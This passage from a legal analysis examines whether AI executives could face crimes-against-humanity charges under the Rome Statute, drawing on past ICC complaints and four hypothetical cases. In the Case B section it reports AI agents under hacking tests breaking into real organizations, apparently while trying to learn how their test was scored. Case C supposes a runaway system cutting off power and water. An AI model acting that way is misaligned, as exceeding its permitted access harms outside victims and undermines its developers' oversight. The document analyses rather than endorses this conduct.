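Even without the policy requirement, the leaders in Case A would not be guilty, because they have killed or injured nobody. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent and an attack directed against civilians, which the Kunarac judges demanded even though they rejected the policy requirement.

The change would help a prosecutor somewhat if a court had already accepted the argument about fear, because the prosecutor would no longer have to prove that the company had a policy of terrifying the public. But the prosecutor would still have to show that the company's conduct was aimed at the public, and would rely on much the same evidence. If an executive's emails failed to prove a policy of attack, they would be unlikely to prove that the executive was targeting anyone.

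Deleting the policy requirement would matter much more for a person who wants to kill. Suppose an engineer at an AI company intentionally kills thousands of people by secretly using its system to poison the water in several cities, against his employer's orders. As the Statute stands, he might escape conviction for a crime against humanity because no State or organization encouraged him. In 1996 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, explained that it had included a similar requirement in a draft code to exclude an individual who follows "his own criminal plan". Without the requirement, the Court could treat the engineer's killings as an attack. The amendment would therefore extend the law to lone mass murderers but not to the executives whom critics accuse.

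### The planned United Nations convention

A new definition is most likely to come from the treaty on crimes against humanity that governments are preparing. The treaty would require its members to make these crimes punishable under their own law and to cooperate. This could matter for American developers, because the United States is not a member of the Court and, as Halling noted in 2010, had no criminal statute on crimes against humanity. If it joined the treaty, it would have to adopt one.

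The International Law Commission's 2019 draft keeps the Rome Statute's requirement of a State or organizational policy. Sadat (2026), in *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group*, explains that the Commission adopted the Rome definition, with three changes, to promote uniformity. Apart from dropping the Statute's definition of gender, it never considered the merits of proposals by governments and campaigners to alter the definition or add crimes. The Commission therefore kept the policy requirement because it wanted one definition in both treaties, not because it had weighed and rejected Halling's arguments. The draft still leaves countries free to use a broader definition in their national law.

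The General Assembly launched the negotiations in December 2024 with a resolution from which Russia dissociated itself. The preparatory committee held its first session in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026. *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group* (Smyth, 2026) records nine meetings on the draft, three of which covered the articles on the definition and the general duties of states. Governments had agreed in advance that the chair would not summarize the discussion, so the report does not show who argued for what.

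According to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee*, most states praised the Commission's draft as a starting point, and many were open to adding crimes. Suggestions included gender apartheid, forced marriage, the slave trade, starvation and environmental harm. Germany and Liechtenstein supported the treaty but seemed reluctant to add crimes or amend the draft. Serbia criticized the draft's reliance on the Rome Statute's definition, and some states wanted to depart from that definition fundamentally. None of the new crimes Just Security lists concerns AI.

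Governments had until 30 April 2026 to submit amendments for the text on which the conference will negotiate. Lord, McInnes and colleagues (2026), in *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?*, count 64 proposals, only two of which name disability as a protected category. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, recalls that three advocates warned in January that asking only for what nearly every state would accept "risks pointless concessions". As her title indicates, governments instead asked for a wider crime and narrower machinery. Expanding the list of crimes would not remove the need for a policy, because each new act would have to form part of an attack as the treaty defines it.

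The General Assembly's legal committee returned to the subject in October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Terrorist Acts Meeting Threshold Should Be Treated As Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) reports that India asked for the convention to cover terrorist atrocities that meet the required threshold. That would fit the broad reading of "organization" better than Kaul's, since many terrorist groups look little like a State. Cyprus called the Commission's draft a solid basis for negotiation and wanted to keep the Rome Statute's framework intact, according to *Εγκλήματα κατά της ανθρωπότητας* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

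The United Nations has scheduled the committee's second session for 12 to 15 April 2027, when delegates will prepare the compiled text and discuss the conference's rules of procedure. Those rules could decide whether a large majority can change the definition over the objections of a few states. The conference will meet for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029, according to Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025). Even if the conference dropped the policy requirement, the International Criminal Court would keep applying Article 7 until the court's members amended the Statute.

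## How prosecutors have answered comparable complaints

No judge has ruled on a comparable charge, and nobody appears to have published a complaint asking the Court's Prosecutor to charge AI developers. Someone may have sent one privately. In 2018, when confirming that it had received a complaint about French nuclear tests, the Court told Courthouse News that it treats all complaints as confidential, so the public usually hears of one only if the sender announces it.

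The closest evidence is how the Prosecutor has handled complaints about other dangerous or cruel policies. These complaints all alleged that people had already died or suffered, which makes them stronger than any complaint about Case A, where the system has hurt nobody.

Anyone can send a communication to the Prosecutor's office, so sending one proves very little. In the year to October 2020, the office received 813 communications and set 612 aside as manifestly outside the Court's jurisdiction. In December 2021, British opponents of Covid-19 vaccines sent one that accused Bill Gates and the heads of Pfizer and Moderna, among others, of crimes against humanity.

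### French nuclear tests

Oscar Temaru, a former president of French Polynesia who leads a pro-independence party, told a United Nations committee on 9 October 2018 that his side had complained to the Court a week earlier. JusticeInfo's *France sued for 'crimes' over nuclear tests* reports that he wanted "to hold all the living French presidents accountable" for crimes against humanity. France carried out 193 nuclear tests on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa between the 1960s and the 1990s. France says that French Polynesia accepted the tests, but RNZ's *France taken to International Criminal Court over nuclear tests* (2018) reports that Temaru claims France imposed them by threatening to install a military government.

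Oscar Temaru's complaint against France over its nuclear tests in French Polynesia alleged that islanders had died from what he called "nuclear colonialism". The complainants have not made clear which Article 7 acts they relied on. France accepts that the tests made some people ill, and set up a compensation scheme in 2010.

The complaint resembles the charge against AI developers in one way, since a government exposed people to danger, allegedly without their free consent, for a technology it considered vital. But the Court can try only conduct since 1 July 2002, and France held its last test in January 1996. The complainants would have to argue that the crime continued after 2002, and people's continuing illness does not by itself show that the attack continued. Of the presidents who ordered tests, only Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Jacques Chirac were alive in 2018, and both have since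 died.

The Prosecutor has not announced a decision. A refusal would give almost no guidance on reckless exposure, since the dates alone would justify it. Temaru also had political aims. In *Trouble in Paradise*, an interview with Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, he said that "the only real compensation we're looking for is independence".

### Bolsonaro, Covid-19 and the Amazon

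Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022, was the subject of at least six communications. None is known to have led to an investigation.

| Date | Complainants | Harm alleged | Crimes alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | The Arns Commission and CADHu, Brazilian human rights groups | Attacks on Indigenous peoples and their land | Incitement to genocide; crimes against humanity |
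| April 2020 | Brazilian Association of Jurists for Democracy | Illness and death from Covid-19 | Crimes against humanity |
| July 2020 | Health workers' unions | Covid-19 deaths, including those of health workers | Crimes against humanity |
| January 2021 | The Indigenous chiefs Raoni Metuktire and Almir Suruí | Killings, displacement and destruction of the forest | Crimes against humanity |
| August 2021 | Articulation of Indigenous Peoples of Brazil | Covid-19 deaths and invasions of Indigenous land | Genocide; crimes against humanity |
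| October 2021 | AllRise, an Austrian environmental group | Killings and persecution in the Amazon; heat deaths around the world | Crimes against humanity |

The pandemic complaints are about recklessness on a huge scale. Bolsonaro played down the virus, opposed lockdowns and promoted drugs that did not work. His critics said this amounted to a policy. In January 2021, after examining 3,049 federal regulations from the previous year, researchers at the University of São Paulo and the human rights group Conectas concluded that the government had a strategy to spread the virus and keep the economy open.

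A Brazilian Senate committee also investigated, and on 26 October 2021, when more than 600,000 Brazilians had died, it voted seven to four to recommend charging Bolsonaro with nine offences. One was crimes against humanity under the Rome Statute, in the form of extermination, persecution and other inhumane acts. The senators had dropped homicide and genocide from an earlier draft.

Their vote shows that experienced politicians thought the residual category could cover a public health policy, but it carries little legal authority. A Senate committee can recommend charges but cannot bring them. In July 2022 the office of the prosecutor-general, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, asked the Supreme Court to close most of the resulting inquiries. In September 2025 a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ordered the federal police to investigate the committee's findings. A genuine national investigation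 would keep the case out of the International Criminal Court, so the Prosecutor's silence could have several explanations.

Even a conviction of Bolsonaro would not easily serve as a precedent for prosecuting AI developers, because an AI company's plan succeeds only if the catastrophe does not happen. Bolsonaro's accusers say his government wanted the population to gain immunity by catching COVID-19. If they are right, the plan required people to be infected, and some of them were certain to die.

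AllRise's complaint comes closest to a charge about future harm. AllRise blamed Bolsonaro's government for the loss of about 4,000 square kilometres of rainforest a year, and included an estimate by climate scientists that the resulting emissions would cause more than 180,000 extra deaths from heat by 2100. Most of those deaths have not happened yet, and many of the victims may not have been born.

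Those deaths still differ from the ones that critics of AI fear. Like the contaminated medicine in the earlier example, the heat puts very many people at a small extra risk. If the estimate is right, somebody is virtually certain to die, whereas the leaders in Case A expect that nobody will. AllRise also did not rely on future deaths alone, since it alleged murder and persecution that had already happened in the Amazon. Its claim about heat would face other obstacles, above all that people who die in a heatwave in Karachi are hardly the target of a policy to clear land for cattle in Brazil.

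### Australia's offshore detention

From 2012, Australia sent asylum seekers who arrived by boat to centres on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of the Australian parliament, complained to the Prosecutor in October 2014. His letter did not say what the attack was, but Greg Barns, a barrister who had advised Wilkie, told Grey (2014) that the civilian population was the people travelling by boat and the attack was their detention without trial in inhumane conditions. Barns suggested that the prime minister, Tony Abbott, and the immigration minister, Scott Morrison, might be responsible as architects of the policy.

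The Prosecutor's office replied on 12 February 2020, and Opinio Juris' *The OTP Lets Australia off the Hook* (2020) quotes the main passages. The office accepted that some of the conduct appeared to be severe deprivation of liberty, an underlying act under Article 7(1)(e). People had spent more than a year on average in crowded tents or other primitive shelters, in stifling heat and with poor medical care. Anxiety and depression had led many to harm themselves or attempt suicide, and some had killed themselves.

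The complaint failed on the policy requirement. The office found too little evidence that Australia's failure to improve the conditions, or to stop sending people there, was "deliberately aimed at encouraging an 'attack'". It acknowledged that the government had wanted to deter migrants, but did not find that cruel treatment was a "deliberate, or purposefully designed, aspect" of that policy.

Andrew Wilkie's press notice, *International Criminal Court agrees Australia’s treatment of asylum seekers breaches international law* (2020), presented the prosecutor's reply as a victory and called Australia guilty of crimes against humanity. The prosecutor's office had concluded that Australia's conduct did not amount to crimes against humanity because the contextual elements were missing.

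The Opinio Juris writer, who had helped to prepare a separate complaint on the same subject, thinks the office got the facts badly wrong. A former official said that the government had chosen young-looking children for transfer to send "a deterrent message". If so, the suffering was part of the policy, as a means of deterrence. Opinio Juris' *Australia's Offshore Immigration Detention Policy* (2020) instead calls the policy the prototype of "passively encouraged" crimes against humanity.

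This criticism is persuasive, but it would not help a complaint about AI. The office and its critic disagree about whether Australian officials meant the conditions to be cruel, and both treat that question as decisive. The office would not infer a policy of attack even though thousands of people had been detained and officials could benefit from the suffering, so it would be very unlikely to infer one from an AI developer's research budget.

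In its reply, the office took anxiety and depression seriously as part of the harm that detention had done to identifiable people, but it did not think their treatment was severe enough to be torture. The Opinio Juris writer finds that conclusion hard to reconcile with the office's own description. A complainant who relied on fear or distress among people reading about AI at home should expect at least as much resistance.

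The separate complaint by the Global Legal Action Network and a Stanford Law School clinic, *Communiqué to the Office of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court*, is a closer model for accusing business people because it accuses corporate actors as well as officials. Its list of crimes includes other inhumane acts, and it describes "epidemic levels" of self-harm in the centres. Its senders had received no answer by February 2020.

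### Honduras after the coup

On 28 June 2009 soldiers arrested the Honduran president, Manuel Zelaya, and flew him to Costa Rica. The Prosecutor's office received 31 communications about what followed. FIDH, an international human rights federation, and its partners sent two of them, in 2009 and 2012, alleging political persecution, killings, disappearances, sexual crimes and forcible displacement, according to FIDH's *Questions and answers on the decision of the Prosecutor*. The office opened a preliminary examination, the stage before an investigation, in November 2010 and closed it in October 2015.

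The ICC Office of the Prosecutor gives its reasons in *Situation in Honduras* (2015), which divides the complaints into three groups. The lack of a policy was decisive only for the group about the months after the coup. For that period the office counted seven to twelve alleged killings at demonstrations and checkpoints, six to more than twenty alleged targeted killings, and 3,000 to 4,500 detentions, along with torture and rape. It accepted that opponents of the new regime could be a civilian population and that the gravest abuses could form a course of conduct.

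The office also considered evidence of planning, including the regime's decrees restricting movement and assembly and a "crisis room" set up in the presidential palace to coordinate the police and the army. It concluded that the regime had a plan to take power and control the country, but that this plan "did not entail or amount to a policy to commit an attack" on its opponents.

The office added that the attack would have been neither widespread nor systematic. The number of serious crimes was small relative to the large population allegedly under attack, and many demonstrations had gone ahead undisturbed. Far more people had suffered curfews, limits on speech and brief detention, but these did not amount to any of the acts listed in Article 7.

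The complaints about the years after the November 2009 election alleged more than 150 killings of activists, journalists, lawyers and others. The office thought ordinary crime and drug trafficking might explain the killings, and it found too little connecting them to amount to a course of conduct, so it did not consider whether a policy lay behind them.

The office reached the same result for the Bajo Aguán, a palm-oil region where complainants alleged that more than 100 members of peasant movements, their relatives and associates had been killed. Private companies there had hired security firms to hold disputed land, and people accused the guards of some of the violence, but the office attributed most of the crimes to gangs and drug cartels.

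These complaints failed to meet a low standard. To open an investigation, the office needs only a reasonable basis for believing that a crime "has been or is being committed", not proof of guilt. That wording excludes crimes that may be committed later. A complaint about Case A would therefore have to show that a crime is already happening, which again depends on the claim that living under the threat is itself an injury.

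### How much weight a refusal bears

The reasoning on Honduras deserves more weight than the reply to Wilkie. The office spent five years on Honduras, sent three missions and consulted Leila Sadat, then the Prosecutor's special adviser on crimes against humanity. It published its analysis and called the situation a "borderline case". The reply to Wilkie was a four-page letter, qualified throughout by phrases such as "at this stage".

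Prosecutors, not judges, made both decisions. The office describes its findings on Honduras as preliminary and open to revision if new facts emerge, and the Statute lets it reconsider any communication on the same basis. The sender of a communication cannot appeal, because only the Security Council or a state that has formally referred a situation can ask judges to review a refusal.

Judges sometimes disagree with the Prosecutor. In 2013 the Comoros referred Israel's deadly raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, and the Prosecutor declined to investigate because she thought the case was not grave enough. Pretrial judges asked her in 2015 to reconsider. She refused twice more, and the judges eventually let the matter rest. No judges reviewed her refusal on Honduras or the reply to Wilkie, so these are evidence of how experienced prosecutors read the policy requirement, not of what a court would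 decide.

The prosecutor's silence is weaker evidence about the law than a reasoned decision, because the office may think a complaint hopeless, still be studying it or have too few staff. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the law from its silence on the communications about Bolsonaro and the French nuclear tests. These examples do show that complainants cannot count on a reasoned answer.

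### The Prosecutor's policies on the environment and computers

In December 2025 the office published two policies on subjects that, like AI, the Statute hardly mentions. These policies guide the Prosecutor's staff in choosing and preparing cases, but they cannot change the definition of a crime, and judges need not follow them.

The environmental policy, published on 4 December, sets out how the prosecutor's office may use its existing powers, according to the Environmental Law Institute. Sarliève and Martini (2026), in *From Policy to Practice*, welcomed the policy, writing that severe environmental harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime". That is true only if the harm is part of a crime already in the Statute. Ecocide remains a separate proposal.

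Damage to nature may help to prove a crime, as when someone poisons a river to drive out the people who drink from it, or it may show how grave a crime was. A draft of the policy drew this distinction, and in comments on the draft, Sarlieve and Martini (2025) asked the office to explain more clearly how the distinction would work in practice.

The policy supports a broad reading of crimes against humanity. According to the Conflict and Environment Observatory's *Has the ICC just advanced accountability for wartime environmental damage?*, toxic contamination or the destruction of water systems may contribute to extermination, forcible transfer or other inhumane acts, even in peacetime. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* lists displacement, great suffering or injury, and death as the human consequences that concern the prosecutor's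 office, and adds that company officers could face charges.

Critics of AI can take some encouragement from this, because the office is willing to treat an indirect, slow-moving cause as a means of committing an inhumane act, and to look at executives as well as soldiers. But in each of these examples, the contamination has already reached people.

The prosecutor's cyber policy, which the American Society of International Law dates to 3 December 2025, takes a similar approach. The March consultation draft, ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes* (2025), defines its subject as committing the Statute's crimes by cyber means, or helping others to commit them. Chatham House's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* (2026) states the underlying principle that an international crime is a crime "whether committed using a gun or a computer". On this principle,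 the novelty of AI would not protect a defendant, and prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the offence.

CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* explains that the policy does not widen the Court's jurisdiction, which covers ordinary hacking only when it is part of a crime under the Statute. The break-ins in Case B are therefore a matter for national police. The Filipino Times' *ICC launches new policy to prosecute cyber-enabled international crimes* gives more serious examples, such as attacks on essential services that kill or seriously injure people.

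Employees of technology companies have reason to read the policy. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* notes that armed forces increasingly depend on private firms for cloud storage and AI tools, and warns that people who "purposefully facilitate" an international crime may be criminally responsible for it. This warning matters for Case D, where a government uses a company's system against civilians, but not for Case A.

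## What would change if people were harmed

Case A has no victims, unless fear counts as an injury. The other three cases give a prosecutor stronger grounds, but AI executives could be prosecuted under Article 7 only in Case D, where a government uses a company's system against civilians.

### Case B: the break-ins of 2026

The largest known break-in took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an independent organization that measures what AI systems can do, also investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the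 attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, reporting that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

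The victims were organizations and the people who had to repair the damage. Working through the night to restore a server is hard, and a person whose private files an agent has copied may be badly upset, but neither harm is close to the "great suffering, or serious injury" that Article 7(1)(k) requires. No other act listed in Article 7(1) resembles breaking into a computer.

The harm could become serious enough if the agents instead shut down a hospital's computers and patients suffered greatly, spending days in agony waiting for surgery. The prosecutor would then have to prove intent, which could be easier in Case B than in Case A. Suppose a company's own tests show that its agents break into an outside system in one task out of every hundred, and the company sets them a thousand tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance that no break-in occurs is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The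 leaders would be virtually certain that a break-in would follow, which is the standard the Court applies. But Article 30 would require them to know that people would suffer greatly as a result, and they would know only that the agents would get into somebody's computer.

The attack and the policy that Article 7 requires are also missing. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to target Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to attack anyone. A company that carried on as before would look much worse, but its leaders would still be reckless at most.

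Ordinary hacking laws may not apply to the executives either. The main American and British offences apply only when a person intentionally gains access, and in these incidents no person meant to enter the victims' systems. The victims would probably do better to sue for their losses.

### Case C: thousands of deaths by accident

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence and sentenced each of them to two years in prison. Warren Anderson, who had run the parent company, never stood trial because the United States did not extradite him. Many people thought the sentences were disgracefully light, though the managers had run a dangerous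 plant badly without intending to kill anyone.

Case C has the same structure. An AI system disables a region's electricity and water supply, and thousands die before anyone can stop it. The deaths supply the harm that Case A lacks. If the company's negligence caused them, a national court could convict its managers much as the Indian court did. Under Article 7, the other elements remain missing:

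- **Intent.** The leaders knew that people might die, but they were not virtually certain of it.
- **Attack.** Civilians were not the primary target, because the company had no target.
- **Policy.** The company planned to build the system, and the deaths happened in spite of its plans.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, separates crimes that people commit with AI from harm that an AI system causes by itself. A person who uses the system as a tool is responsible for the crime. When the system acts autonomously and unpredictably, there may be no person whose wrongful act explains the result, which some scholars call a "hard AI crime". A few of them would punish the system itself. Coco agrees with the majority who reject this, because an AI system has no guilty mind and cannot experience punishment.

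Some lawyers would lower the mental standard instead. Coco discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal for strict liability where an AI-enabled attack is "ultrahazardous". Her factors for deciding this include the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could eliminate it, and how unusual the activity is. If the critics are right about frontier AI, all of these favour calling its development ultrahazardous. But Carpenter is writing about attacks, and Case C involves no attack. Member states would also have to amend the Statute, and prosecutors would still have to prove a policy to attack civilians, which is separate from the accused's state of mind.

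The Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of extended joint criminal enterprise would be hard to apply to AI developers. It makes members of a criminal plan responsible for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. A prosecutor might cite the chief executives' own predictions of catastrophe to show that the harm was foreseeable, but the original plan must be criminal, and building an AI system is not. Coco adds that somebody must have committed the further crime, which a machine cannot do. The doctrine also does not appear in the Rome Statute, and the Court has not used it.

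The answer could change if the company had a chance to stop the deaths. Suppose that by the second day its engineers can shut the system down, but the chief executive refuses because the same system runs the company's most profitable service. Since he now knows that patients on ventilators will die if the power stays off, he intends the later deaths in the sense of Article 30, although he did not intend the earlier ones. Coco thinks someone with a duty to stop a system who deliberately leaves it running may count as a perpetrator by omission.

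This would be a strong murder case in a national court. A charge under Article 7 would still require a policy to attack civilians. The best argument that one existed would be to compare the company to a government that keeps seizing grain after it learns that villagers are starving. No court has decided whether knowingly continuing in this way is enough to show that a company had such a policy.

### Case D: providing the means

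In Case D, officials use a company's system to pick out members of a minority, and soldiers kill them. The officials' crime already includes the harm, the attack and the policy, so the prosecutor has to show only that the company's executives were responsible for their part in it, not that the company had a policy of its own.

An executive who helps to plan the killings may be a co-perpetrator. For co-perpetration, the Court requires a common plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime, and a contribution without which the plan would fail. Most suppliers would be accomplices at worst, in a position similar to that of Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the pesticide Zyklon B to the Nazi concentration camps.

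Zyklon B was a pesticide, and the camps used some of it to kill lice and other vermin. In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the gas, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecutor had to prove that the accused knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and sentenced both to death. It acquitted Drosihn after hearing that he had no influence over the sales. An AI system, like the pesticide, can be used lawfully or to kill people, and a court would probably draw a similar distinction between the executives who approved a contract and the engineers who only worked on the product.

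### What an accomplice must want

Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime, "including providing the means for its commission". Supplying an AI system that soldiers use to find their victims would fit these words. Lawyers disagree about how much the assistance must contribute to the crime. Rethinking SLIC's *The easy way out* finds no particular threshold in the provision, whereas Coco sees good reasons to follow the older tribunals, which required a substantial effect on the crime. Supplying a system that identifies victims would qualify under either reading, but supplying a chatbot used to edit a ministry's memos might not meet the stricter requirement.

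The harder requirement is that the accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An executive who sells the system for money might lack that purpose, and might even prefer that the customer killed nobody. In 2016 the Court's judges convicted Bemba and several associates of interfering with witnesses at his trial, and held that knowing one's conduct will help a crime is not enough for this kind of liability.

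Under customary international law, knowledge may be enough. The Special Court for Sierra Leone took that view in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, who had helped rebels knowing of their crimes. A national court that applied the customary rule could therefore convict an executive whom the International Criminal Court would acquit on the same evidence.

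Coco illustrates the difference with an intelligence officer who oversees developing an AI surveillance system that flags people by ethnic and religious profiling. The officer recognizes the system's biases and potential for misuse, but thinks national security justifies it. The government later uses the results to round up members of the profiled group and detain them arbitrarily. In Coco's view, this could amount to persecution, and the officer's work helped make it possible. Whether the officer is guilty of aiding and abetting depends on whether the law requires that the officer acted in order to facilitate the crime.

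A private contractor who built the same system would face the same question. Even under the customary rule, a prosecutor would have to show more than awareness that somebody might misuse the system one day, because almost any surveillance tool can be abused. The Yugoslavia tribunal required the helper to know at least that a crime would probably follow. The ICCBA, an association of lawyers who practise at the Court, has already raised an example like Coco's. In comments on the Prosecutor's draft cyber policy, it asked for separate treatment of AI and cited the targeting of protected populations by predictive policing tools.

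### What an accomplice must know

Article 25(3)(d) poses a greater legal risk to a supplier. It covers someone who intentionally contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client means to use it for crime.

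The Court convicted Germain Katanga on this basis in 2014 for his part in an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. He originally faced trial as a principal, but the majority found him guilty as an accessory, partly because he had helped supply the attackers with weapons.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue for extending the reasoning in *Katanga* to military AI. They argue that a programmer, procurement officer or commander who knowingly contributes to an AI system with a substantial risk of unlawful harm could be an accessory to the acts of that system, which they call a "digital co-perpetrator". They link the contributor's state of mind to *dolus eventualis*, the acceptance of a possible harm.

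This reads too much into the judgment. The majority held that Katanga had to know that the group intended each particular crime, not just that it had a general criminal intention. The Court's appeal judges have also rejected a standard based on accepting a risk. Article 25(3)(d) refers to "a group of persons", which, as Coco points out, excludes a system that acts without clear human direction. Katanga is a much better precedent against an executive who supplies a group he knows is planning a massacre.

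The date the executive learns of the plan will often be decisive. Suppose he sells an interior ministry a system for finding missing persons in January. In March, newspapers report that the police are arresting members of one minority. He renews the contract in June, although his engineers told him in May that ministry staff were using the system to list that minority's home addresses and that soldiers had been killing the people on the lists.

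He makes the January sale innocently. The press reports in March should worry him, but he could reasonably doubt that they concerned his product. After the warning in May he knows what the officials intend, and every update or hour of computing time he provides from then on may be an intentional contribution to the killings that follow. He also knows of the attack by then, and a crime against humanity requires that knowledge.

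Many AI companies run their systems on their own computers and can see at least some of what customers do. The executive in this example could cut off the ministry within hours, whereas a rifle supplier loses control of the rifles on delivery. That makes it easier to prove that he chose to continue. It may also tempt companies to monitor customers less closely, since a supplier who never learns how officials use a system is harder to convict.

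Company rules on acceptable use could become evidence for the prosecution or the defence. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI revised its policy to allow some defence work while prohibiting uses such as weapons development and large-scale surveillance that violates human rights. It treats such limits as commitments that companies can change. An executive could cite a ban on persecution to show that he never meant to assist it. If he waived the ban for a ministry that was already rounding people up, its existence would show that he had recognized the danger.

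### Companies that supply targeting systems

*Contemporary accomplices* (2026), an article by Rosa Villar Orero on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, examines whether companies that provide AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute. The same rules on accomplices apply to crimes against humanity.

A targeting system is harder to judge than the ministry's list, because its ordinary purpose is to help an army kill, and much of that killing is lawful. A supplier may intend the deaths of enemy fighters without intending any crime. The prosecutor has to prove that the supplier wanted to help with unlawful attacks, or knew that the people using the system intended them.

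Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. They cite press reports that it initially marked as many as 37,000 men, that up to a tenth of its identifications were wrong, and that analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each. On those figures, it could have misidentified as many as 3,700 people. Israel's military has denied that it uses AI to decide who is a terrorist and says its systems are aids for analysts.

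A supplier who knew of such an error rate would know that the army was likely to kill some civilians by mistake. That could help prove a war crime if commanders ignored the errors. It would not by itself show an attack on a civilian population, since the army would still be trying to hit fighters. The case against the supplier would be much stronger if he knew that commanders had deliberately set the system to mark civilians.

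### Superior responsibility and "digital subordinates"

Article 28 makes superiors criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if the superiors fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or report them for prosecution. This appeals to people who want to hold leaders accountable for AI, because the superior need not have wanted the crime. A military commander is liable if he "should have known" of it.

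Scharf and Bazzy would apply this rule to machines. They argue that courts should treat an AI system that recommends targets as a commander's "digital subordinate". The commander's duties to train his troops, intervene and impose discipline would then extend to the system. He would have to make sure that developers had designed and tested it to respect the laws of war, and he would have to monitor it and stop it when it went wrong. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, since punishing software serves no purpose. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind, because these people make many of the choices that officers in the field once made.

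The proposal to treat a general as the superior of an AI targeting system addresses a real problem. If an analyst approves a target in twenty seconds because the computer recommended it, the analyst may sincerely believe that the target is a fighter. The programmer never sees the strike, and the general has delegated the decision, so everyone can blame someone else. Under the proposal, the general would at least have to find out how the system works.

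The text of Article 28 is the main obstacle. It makes a superior responsible for crimes "committed by" forces or subordinates under his control, and only a person can commit a crime. For this reason, Coco doubts that an AI system can be a subordinate, and cites Alessandra Spadaro's article *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. Control over a weapon also differs from authority over people, who can understand an order and refuse it. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that these systems are not sentient and do not decide autonomously, which makes it more natural to call them tools.

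Scharf and Bazzy describe AI systems as "analogous" to subordinates, which may conflict with Article 22's ban on extending crimes by analogy. They could answer that Article 28 assigns responsibility for crimes rather than defining them, but judges would probably hesitate to avoid the ban on that basis.

Article 28 is less useful against AI companies for two other reasons. The "should have known" standard applies to military commanders and people who effectively act as such. A civilian superior, such as a chief executive, must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Article 28 also requires effective control, and in Case C the company has lost control of its system.

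Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes a presumption that would shift the burden of evidence to those with superior responsibility, because outsiders often cannot discover why an AI system did what it did. The army or the company does hold most of this evidence. But Article 67 of the Statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the Court could hardly adopt such a presumption unless member states changed the text.

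Article 28 has a more conventional use in Case D. Suppose a company's regional director knowingly helps the ministry find its victims, and the chief executive reads a clear internal warning and does nothing. The director is a human subordinate who may be an accomplice to the killings. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in 2007 that a superior can be responsible for subordinates who helped with a crime as well as for those who carried it out. If the Court took the same view, the chief executive could be liable for failing to stop the director.

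### Results for the four cases

The results assume, as before, that the Court could hear each case.

| Case | Harm | Intent | Attack on civilians | Policy | Likely result under Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dangerous system that does no damage | None, unless fear counts | None as to deaths; disputed as to fear | No | To build AI | Not guilty |
| B: agents break into outside computers | Loss and disruption, short of great suffering | Perhaps as to break-ins, but not as to suffering | No | To build and test AI | Not guilty |
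| C: loss of control kills thousands | Yes | No, unless leaders knowingly let the deaths continue | No | To build AI; arguable if they let the deaths continue | Not guilty, with a possible exception if they let the deaths continue |
| D: officials who direct the killing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if widespread or systematic | The government's policy to attack | Guilty |
| D: executives who supply the system | Yes, through the officials' crime | Purpose of helping, or knowledge that the officials intend the crime | Yes; the executives must know of it | The government's policy is enough | Guilty if the prosecutor proves that purpose or knowledge |
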